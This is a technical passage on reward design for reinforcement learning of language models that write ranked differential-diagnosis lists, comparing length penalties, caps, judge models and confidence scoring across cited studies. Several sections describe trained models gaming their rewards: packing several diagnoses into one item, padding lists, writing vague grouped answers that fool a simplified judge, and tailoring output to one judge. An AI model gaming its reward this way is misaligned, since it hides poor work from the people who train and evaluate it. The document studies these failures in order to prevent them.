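| Multiply by 17/(16 + *L*) | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 | No |
| Four free, then subtract 0.01(*L* − 4)² | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Only beyond four |
| Multiply by closeness to four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |

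Dividing the reward by *L* always produces a list of one candidate, because adding a second doubles the divisor but raises the expected reciprocal rank by at most half.

The factor 17/(16 + *L*) is the F-score discount for set-valued prediction with *β* = 4, here multiplied by the reciprocal rank. The factor gives nearly the same lists as λ = 0.05 but never reaches zero. A list that contains the correct answer keeps 2.4% of its reward at 700 candidates and 2.8% at 600, so a model that starts with very long lists can still learn that shorter ones score higher.

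### A free allowance

Another design penalizes only the part of a list beyond a certain length. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied such a penalty to a LinkedIn model that summarizes what a member is looking for in a job. A larger language model read each summary and predicted how the member would respond to job postings, and the summarizing model earned a reward when the prediction was right. Like a list reward, this encouraged length, because a longer summary was more likely to contain something that helped the prediction.

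Without a limit, the summaries grew so fast that Arora and colleagues stopped the run early. An instruction to write two or three sentences slowed the growth but did not end it. They then subtracted

$$10^{-5}\,(n-150)^2$$

from the reward of any summary with more than 150 tokens, where *n* is the number of tokens. A summary of 200 tokens loses 0.025, one of 300 loses 0.225, and one of about 470 loses a full point, as much as a correct prediction earned in one version of the reward. The length settled at around 150 tokens.

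Writing up to the allowance makes sense for summaries, where the designer wants a single length. In differential diagnosis, the model fills every place the penalty doesn't cover, even when fewer candidates would do. The case with a strong favorite in the table gets four candidates because the second, third and fourth each add a little reward without a penalty. An allowance therefore works better for a screen with room for a fixed number of diagnoses than for a doctor who wants a short list when the answer is clear.

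A limit on one kind of length can leave another unrestricted. In some runs, the same model added a new paragraph with a ranked list of jobs that the member might like, although nobody had asked for one. Arora and colleagues stopped this with a reward of −1 for any output of more than one paragraph, partly because they had no reliable way to check such lists for every member. Similarly, a model can avoid a penalty on the number of candidates by putting several diagnoses into one item.

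### Closeness to a reference length

Xu and colleagues knew the right length in advance, because their model had to rank a given set of *n* page images. Their length term is

$$1-\frac{|L-n|}{n}$$

which is 1 for a list of exactly *n*, falls equally for missing and extra items, and turns negative once the list is more than twice as long as it should be. In free-text diagnosis there is no such *n*. A designer could set it to four, but then every patient gets four candidates, as the last row of the table shows, and the model loses reward for naming only one even when it is certain. The term becomes more useful if *n* varies by question. It could be the number of valid answers, where experts have listed them all, or the number of candidates above the cost threshold in a set of lists prepared beforehand.

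Because Xu and colleagues merge duplicates first, this term does not penalize repeated page numbers. Repeats are often the problem in free-text lists, so a penalty for diagnosis should count every line the model writes.

### Lessons from penalties on reasoning

Researchers have tested length penalties far more thoroughly on reasoning than on lists. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), Zhang, Huang and colleagues first trained three small models on mathematics without a length penalty, then continued training with one. The penalty is a small fixed amount per token that totals 0.1 for a response of the maximum length, and it applies to wrong answers as well as right ones.

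| Model | Accuracy without charge | Tokens | Accuracy with charge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 68.2% | 686 | 71.4% | 496 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0% | 672 | 71.2% | 405 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 77.2% | 1,929 | 80.4% | 1,105 |

Shorter responses were slightly more accurate in all three cases, a kind of result that Zhang and colleagues call a free lunch. Much of the reasoning they removed was repetition, which does not help a model reach the answer. Nohara and colleagues found that accuracy often peaks at a medium reasoning length and then levels off or declines. A designer should not expect the same gain from shorter lists, because removing candidates can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. In the medical study, coverage fell at every value of λ.

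Training first without a penalty is also risky for lists, because the model may learn to write hundreds of candidates and already be past the cutoff when the penalty is introduced. With the medical study's formula, it is safer to apply the penalty from the start.

Several features of these penalties do transfer to lists. One is to judge length relative to other answers to the same question. A method called RLOO-LP, which Nohara and colleagues tested, gives a correct response the reward

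$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{n-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct responses to that question, and *σ* is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With *α* = 0.5 and correct lists of 10, 20 and 30 candidates, the rewards would be about 0.87, 0.75 and 0.63. No correct list drops to zero, so the method can work on a model whose lists start out very long. But lists of 3, 4 and 5 candidates would get the same three rewards. The pressure does not ease as the lists approach a sensible length, and only the loss of correct answers holds it back.

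Another method in the comparison, ALP, multiplies a per-token penalty by the share of responses to the question that were correct, counting at least one as correct. With eight responses per question, the penalty is eight times as high when all are correct as when none are. This scaling suits lists because extra candidates are most useful on the questions where the model is least certain. Like the fixed penalty, ALP's penalty also applies to responses that miss the correct answer.

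*Magistral* penalizes responses only when they come within a set distance of a hard length limit. The penalty then grows steadily to 0.1, a tenth of what a correct answer earns. For a list with a maximum of twenty candidates, the penalty could start after the fifteenth and add 0.02 for each additional one. Lists of up to fifteen would lose nothing, even if the reader wanted only four, so this penalty prevents runaway lists but does not set the usual length. A similar penalty on tokens instead of candidates would also penalize responses that run to the limit without producing a readable list.

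Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to follow three length instructions, each with its own penalty. A correct answer lost 0.3 if it exceeded a quarter of the maximum length under the "short" instruction or half under the "moderate" one, and lost nothing under the "long" one. A hospital whose automatic check needs twenty candidates and whose doctors need four could try training one model to follow two such instructions, one for each list length. The method has worked for reasoning but hasn't been tested for controlling the number of candidates in a list.

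### Setting the penalty before training

A designer can find a reasonable starting value from a few hundred lists, before spending anything on training.

1. **Measure where the right answers fall.** As described earlier, this means counting *f*ₖ, the share of questions whose first correct candidate is at position *k*, in the untrained model's lists. If a judge model will compute the training reward, the same judge should do this marking.
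2. **Compute the curve.** The running total of *f*ₖ/*k* gives the average reciprocal-rank reward at each length, and the running total of *f*ₖ gives the average any-position reward.
3. **Choose the form.** A fixed charge with a ceiling suits models that often miss or already write long lists. The multiplied penalty is simple and keeps rewards between 0 and 1, but it needs a starting model whose lists are mostly below the cutoff. An allowance is suitable when every reader wants the same number of candidates.
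4. **Find the range of λ or *c* that makes the desired length the best one.** The target itself comes from the costs of a miss and of a wrong candidate.
5. **Run a pilot** with values inside and on either side of that range.

Suppose the measured shares for the first five positions are the same as the patient's probabilities, and 2% of questions have their first correct candidate in sixth place. The ranges are then:

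| Desired length | λ, multiplied penalty | *c*, fixed charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.158 | above 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.062 to 0.158 | 0.033 to 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.023 to 0.062 | 0.013 to 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.011 to 0.023 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.006 to 0.011 | 0.003 to 0.006 |

For a list of four, the pilot could try λ = 0.008, 0.016 and 0.03, all far below the smallest value in the medical study. At λ = 0.016, a correct list still gets a positive reward until it reaches 64 candidates, so the cutoff is also much less of a problem.

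Under the reciprocal-rank reward, only a narrow range of λ allows long lists. If the automatic check needs twenty candidates, λ has to be below about 0.0009, because a twentieth candidate with a probability of 1% adds only 0.0005 to the reward. Under the any-position reward, the same candidate adds 0.01, and any λ between about 0.001 and 0.009 gives a list of twenty. The any-position reward may therefore be easier to tune for high coverage from long lists, provided that the order of the candidates does not affect the check.

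These ranges assume that all lists have the same length and that the model's ranking does not change during training. Both assumptions are only approximately true, and standard GRPO also distorts the effect of λ. Nohara and colleagues found that the best strength of a reasoning penalty differed between methods and between models, so a value that worked elsewhere still needs to be tested in a pilot. Each setting needs at least two runs, given that the medical study's two unpenalized runs averaged 4.7 and 17.0 candidates.

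The pilot should record both the median and the average list length. If the median is on target but the average is far above it, the model is failing to end a few lists, and raising λ to correct them would shorten all the others too. If correct lists often score 0, the cutoff is too low for the model's current lists. A sudden fall in response length may mean the model has stopped reasoning before it answers, as it did at λ = 0.3.

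Finally, the penalized model's lists should cover more questions than the unpenalized model's lists do when cut to the same average length. If they don't, the designer can drop the penalty and cut the unpenalized model's lists instead.

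## Limiting lists without a length penalty

Because a length penalty is hard to set, designers may prefer to limit lists in other ways. They can fix the number of candidates, change the training data, change the rule for matching answers, or reward the model for stopping. The calculations below are not from published sources unless one is cited.

### A fixed number of candidates

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of candidates in a list, such as five. A scoring program can enforce the cap by giving longer lists no reward, but if every list in a GRPO group is too long, the model learns nothing from that group. The program can instead score only the first five candidates, so that every list gets a usable reward. The model can still write more than five, so it helps to stop the response when the model starts a sixth line.

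Capping the list length lowers expected reciprocal rank only slightly. The patient in the earlier examples had five candidates with probabilities from 0.40 down to 0.03, and many unlikely ones. Listing all ninety gives an expected reciprocal rank of 0.548, and listing only the first five gives 0.527. Coverage falls much more, from 100% to 73%.

Within the cap, an extra candidate still never lowers the reward, so training encourages the model to fill every place. It lists five candidates for a patient with one diagnosis at probability 0.90 and also for a patient with ten diagnoses at 0.10 each. The first list almost certainly contains the answer and the second has a 50% chance of containing it, but the reader can't tell this from their length.

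In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give exactly three different answers. The reward was the number of correct answers among the three, and a format reward checked that they differed. One test used DDXPlus, a dataset that gives a set of plausible diagnoses for each case. In the table, single-answer accuracy is that of the first answer in the list or, when the model answered three separate times, of a random one of the three.

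| Model | Correct diagnoses per three answers | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for three | 0.31 | 24% | 1,131 |
| Trained to give one, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Trained to give one, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| Trained to give three | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

The model trained to give three answers found more of the valid diagnoses, and it used little more than half as many tokens as sampling three times. But its first answer was right less often than that of a model trained to give only one. Puri and colleagues also trained models to give two, four and five answers, and the number of correct diagnoses rose with each added answer, as expected when cases have several valid answers. Designers can't infer from this how many answers a reader wants.

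### Cutoffs in the reward

A reward can also pay only for answers that reach certain places. Li, Belligundu and colleagues (2026), in *RRCM*, used such a reward to train a model that recommends the next book, film or album to a user. If *r* is the position of the right item, the accuracy part of the reward is

$$R = \sum_{n} w_n\,[\,r \le n\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the item is within the first *n* places and 0 otherwise. The paper gives 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 as an example of the cutoffs. With equal weights of 0.2, an item in first place would earn 1, one in second to fifth place 0.8, and one in fiftieth place 0.4.

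These deep cutoffs are harmless in *RRCM* because the model writes only one title and a search program ranks the catalogue by similarity to it, so the model can't lengthen the list. A model that wrote its own list would have a strong incentive to produce a hundred candidates, since fiftieth place would earn twenty times as much as under reciprocal rank. For such a model, the designer should drop the deep cutoffs and keep perhaps 1, 3 and 5, although adding candidates after the fifth still wouldn't lower the reward.

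Leaving the list to a search program would be difficult in diagnosis because diseases with similar names are often poor alternatives to each other. A search for neighbors of "pulmonary embolism" might well return "fat embolism" before "pneumonia", even though a doctor is more likely to need "pneumonia".

### Multiple-choice questions in the training data

A response to a multiple-choice question ends after one answer, so rewarding it reinforces stopping. Taveekitworachai and colleagues added 19,778 multiple-choice questions to the 14,382 open-ended questions from their main runs. Models trained on this mixture wrote lists averaging 4.9 candidates with the reciprocal-rank reward and 10.4 with the any-position reward.

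The main runs, without multiple-choice questions, had averaged 17.0 and 5.9, so the mixture was associated with shorter lists under one reward and longer lists under the other. Even the shorter average may be due to chance, because a second reciprocal-rank run without the mixture averaged 4.7. There is also reason to expect a weak effect. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same question, so training on multiple-choice questions never involves comparing a long list with a short one. These questions can affect lists only through the weights that both tasks share.

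Another idea is to train on multiple-choice questions first and on lists afterwards. Taveekitworachai and colleagues favor this order because AlphaMed, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, kept its lists short, while four other models came to write lists of hundreds of items. This evidence comes from only one model, and the paper describes that model inconsistently. The main text describes AlphaMed as free of the problem, but the appendix includes it among the models with very long responses, even though its lists were short.

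AlphaMed is built on Qwen2.5 7B, so the two can be compared more directly. Trained on the any-position reward without the earlier stage, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 5.9 candidates and reached 56.6% coverage. AlphaMed averaged 4.8 and reached 57.3%, so the earlier stage made little visible difference. m1, also built on Qwen2.5 7B, had learned multiple choice by imitating written examples, and its lists still grew to hundreds of candidates. Staged training may still be worth doing because AlphaMed kept its ability to answer multiple-choice questions after learning to write lists.

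### A judge in place of string matching

Using a language model to match answers by meaning removes the incentive to list several wordings of the same diagnosis. Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept the reciprocal-rank formula but used GPT-4.1 Mini to identify which candidate, if any, matched the stored answer. The MRR and the first coverage column in the table are based on matches made by a language model.

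| Training reward | Candidates per list | Average position of the correct one | Coverage | Coverage by exact match | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-position, string matching | 5.9 | 2.07 | 56.6% | 22.1% | 40.3% |
| Reciprocal rank, string matching | 17.0 | 2.11 | 61.6% | 21.0% | 44.9% |
| Reciprocal rank, judge | 4.5 | 1.64 | 60.9% | 14.9% | **48.7%** |

The judge-trained model nearly matched the coverage of the 17-candidate lists with about a quarter as many candidates, and it placed the right diagnosis higher. It did worse on exact matches, probably because nothing in its training rewarded the benchmark's wording.

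The shorter lists could be due to chance, since another reciprocal-rank run averaged 4.7 candidates with string matching. Chance is a less likely explanation for the higher MRR, since the two string-matching runs reached only 44.9% and 41.6%. However, the same judge, with the same instructions, graded answers in both training and evaluation, so the model may have learned to give answers that score well with this particular judge. As a partial check, another run replaced GPT-4.1 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash during training. Coverage was about the same, at 59.3%, but accuracy on short answers rose from 30.4% to 43.2%, so the choice of judge can matter a good deal outside the list format.

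The judge's instructions may also have discouraged padding directly. Several of the fourteen rules apply to the list as a whole. The judge should treat a list as invalid if it repeats one concept with slight variations, or if it contains obviously wrong candidates that seem designed to make the first one look better. It can also return no match "if gaming behavior is detected", even when the list contains a correct diagnosis. Padding a list therefore risks losing the entire reward, so these rules act as an unstated length penalty.

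Such a penalty is hard to predict. Under one rule, the judge should accept the first of several similar candidates, but under another, the same repetition is invalid. The rule about obviously wrong candidates requires the judge to guess at intent, and even a good differential diagnosis always includes candidates that turn out to be wrong. A designer who borrows these instructions should resolve the conflict over repetition and use a program to handle repeats consistently.

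Removing the rules did far more damage than their flaws did. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a model against a simplified judge prompt without the rules, MRR fell from 48.7% to 26.2%. The model wrote vague or grouped answers that earned high rewards during training but failed under the full rules at evaluation. Some of the drop reflects the stricter evaluation, which counts a grouped answer as a miss even if it contains the right diagnosis. The missing rules may also not account for all of the exploitation, because the simplified prompt asked the judge for only a number, while the full prompt asked it to reason first.

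Using a judge also adds computation to training. The medical study sampled eight responses to each question and made two passes through the data, so one training run needed about 230,000 judgments.

### Several answers in one item

The medical study's single-answer model packed several answers into one box without a judge, under the substring rule.

For ranked lists, the main weakness of any limit on the number of items is packing, which means putting several answers in one item. Suppose the model writes the patient's five most likely diagnoses on a single line. Under the substring rule, that line matches with probability 0.73 and earns 1 when it does, so the expected reward is 0.73. Packing evades the limit and also removes the rank discount, which reduces the expected reward to 0.527 when the same five diagnoses are on separate lines.

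The scoring program can close most of these gaps with a few rules:

1. **Compare whole items.** After removing capitals and punctuation, an item should equal the stored answer or a listed synonym. Containing it is not enough, since "no evidence of pneumonia" contains "pneumonia".
2. **Limit the length of each item.** The limit can be slightly above the longest accepted answer. The byte limit at TREC-8 had this effect.
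3. **Reject items that name several diagnoses.** Commas, slashes, "and" and "or" are useful signs. The program should check the synonym list first, because "hand, foot and mouth disease" is one diagnosis.
4. **Require enough detail.** A judge should not accept "infection" when the stored answer is "pneumonia".
5. **Count every line.** Repeats and rejected items should use up places in the list, or the model can add them freely.
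6. **Read one list, in one place.** A response with two lists, or with further diagnoses after the list, should earn nothing.

Rejecting a list item that contains several candidates is safer than splitting it and crediting the parts. Splitting can work if each part gets its own rank, but then any error in splitting an item changes the ranks of the candidates below it.

A designer can detect packing during training by comparing the reward with accuracy under exact matching. The single-answer model matched the stored answer exactly on 1.0% of questions, down from 7.9% before training. When asked for lists, it reached 3.6% coverage. Packing can't fully explain that low figure, because comparing the model's average list length with and without empty lists suggests that only about one response in ten contained a list the program could read.

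### Scoring the end of the list

The limits so far make extra candidates impossible or worthless, but a reward can also make stopping valuable. *Quit While Ahead* (Liu, Moffat and colleagues, 2016) proposes doing this for search engines by adding an imaginary final item to every list. This item stands for the system's decision to stop and is scored like any other item. It is worth 1 if the question has no answer, and otherwise the share of all correct answers that are already in the list.

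Applying this to reciprocal rank doesn't change the reward on answerable questions, because only the first correct candidate counts. On a question with no answer, a list of length *L* earns 1/(*L* + 1), so an empty list earns 1 and a list of four earns 0.2.

Unanswerable questions in the training set could therefore restrain lists on other questions too, as long as the model can't tell the two kinds apart. Suppose a quarter of the questions have no answer. If *p* is a candidate's probability of being right when an answer exists, adding it to a list of *L* is worthwhile only when

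$$p > \frac{1}{3(L+2)}$$

The patient above would get three candidates. Once the model learns to recognize the unanswerable questions, it can return empty lists for them and pad the rest again.

A second score in the same paper works on answerable questions as well. It uses the same kind of reader as Rank-Biased Utility, who goes on to the next item with probability *q*. For a question with one stored answer at position *r*, the adjusted score is

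$$(1-q)\,q^{\,r-1} + q^L$$

and a list that misses the answer scores 0. The second term is the value of stopping, and it shrinks with each added candidate. At *q* = 0.9, the earlier list of four with appendicitis in third place scores 0.74. Adding migraine lowers the score to 0.67, while ending the list at appendicitis would have raised it to 0.81.

If *S* is the probability that the answer is already on the list, the next candidate is worth adding when

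$$p > (1-q)\,S$$

The threshold rises as the list covers more of the possibilities. At *q* = 0.95, no fixed cap could produce the best list for all three patients, which has four candidates for the patient above, one for the patient with a diagnosis at probability 0.90, and ten for the patient with ten equally likely candidates.

This score has weaknesses as a training reward. As with the multiplied penalty, a list without the right answer scores 0 at any length. At *q* = 0.95, the value of stopping is almost zero for any list of several hundred candidates, so a model that already writes such lists gets no useful signal to shorten them. Order also has little effect on the score, since moving the right answer from first place to fifth in a list of five lowers it by less than 0.01. A designer who cares about order would have to add a separate reward for it.

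Liu, Moffat and colleagues tested their scores on finished systems, not in training. They rescored 47 sets of results from TREC's 2001 question-answering track, where 49 of 492 questions had no answer. The adjusted scores ranked the systems in almost the same order as the original scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for reciprocal rank and 0.92 for the score that assumes a persistent reader.

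In 2001, systems could list more answers after "NIL", the mark for a question without an answer, and two systems put NIL fifth on every question. A language model could learn the same hedge if "no diagnosis" counts as a candidate. Under the proposed method, a list ends at NIL, so nothing after it counts. Training should also withhold the credit for stopping from any response that ended only because it reached the token limit.

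### A confidence for every candidate

Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that methods for training stated confidence, by Stangel and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues, could show how much likelier one candidate is than the next. As Puri and colleagues describe it, the method of Damani and colleagues asks a model for one answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and pays

$$R = x - (c-x)^2$$

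where *x* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that the model does best by stating its true probability. If that probability is *p*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², and it is lowest when *c* equals *p*.

The designer can subtract each listed candidate's Brier score from the list's reciprocal rank. Suppose the model has two candidates, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 of being correct, and outputs those probabilities. The first adds 0.6 to the expected reciprocal rank and has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, for a net reward of 0.36. The second adds only 0.1/2 = 0.05 and has an expected Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so listing it lowers the expected reward to 0.32.

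The penalty has to add up over the candidates. Puri and colleagues average it instead, which is safe in their design because the list always has three answers. If the model could choose the length, averaging would reward padding:

| Reward | One candidate | Both candidates | Both, plus a certainly wrong one at confidence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reciprocal rank minus summed Brier score | **0.36** | 0.32 | 0.32 |
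| Number correct minus average Brier score | 0.36 | 0.54 | **0.59** |

The wrong candidate in the last column earns nothing itself, but it dilutes the average penalty for the other two.

Summing the Brier scores at full strength produces a list of one for every patient, because a second candidate raises the expected reward only if its probability exceeds 0.5, which is impossible in a well-ordered list. With a weight of *w* on the Brier scores, the candidate at position *k* is worth listing when *w*(1 − *p*) is less than 1/*k*. For unlikely candidates, this depends almost entirely on position. At *w* = 0.25, the best list has four candidates both for the patient with a strong favorite and for the patient with ten equal ones, so the rule behaves much like a cap. A hard maximum on the number of lines is still necessary, because a candidate that is sure to be wrong adds no penalty if it is listed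 at confidence 0.

Even so, the length of the written list would matter much less if the confidences were honest. From the same list, a program could drop candidates with confidence below 4% for the busy doctor and below 0.5% for the automatic check, without retraining the model.

Puri and colleagues tested how the averaged Brier penalty affects calibration by comparing their three-answer model with a version that also received the penalty. On DDXPlus, the average gap between the first answer's stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 0.16 to 0.01. For the confidence that the list contained any correct answer, the gap fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Accuracy dropped slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77 correct diagnoses per list.

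The method did much worse on harder questions. In another test, Puri and colleagues used general-knowledge questions that each had one stored answer, and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's three-answer lists contained the stored answer only 27% of the time, so accurate confidences would have added up to about 0.27 on average. Instead, they tended to add up to 1, and the gap for the list as a whole was still 0.44, compared with 0.47 without the penalty. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency the model had before training, which reinforcement learning did not remove.

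If the confidences total 1 when they should total 0.27, they overstate the candidates' chances almost fourfold. A diagnosis shown at 10% would then have a real chance of about 3%, too low for the doctor's list. Before using confidences to cut lists, a designer can check for this error by comparing their average total with coverage on questions the model has not trained on, preferably counting hard questions separately.
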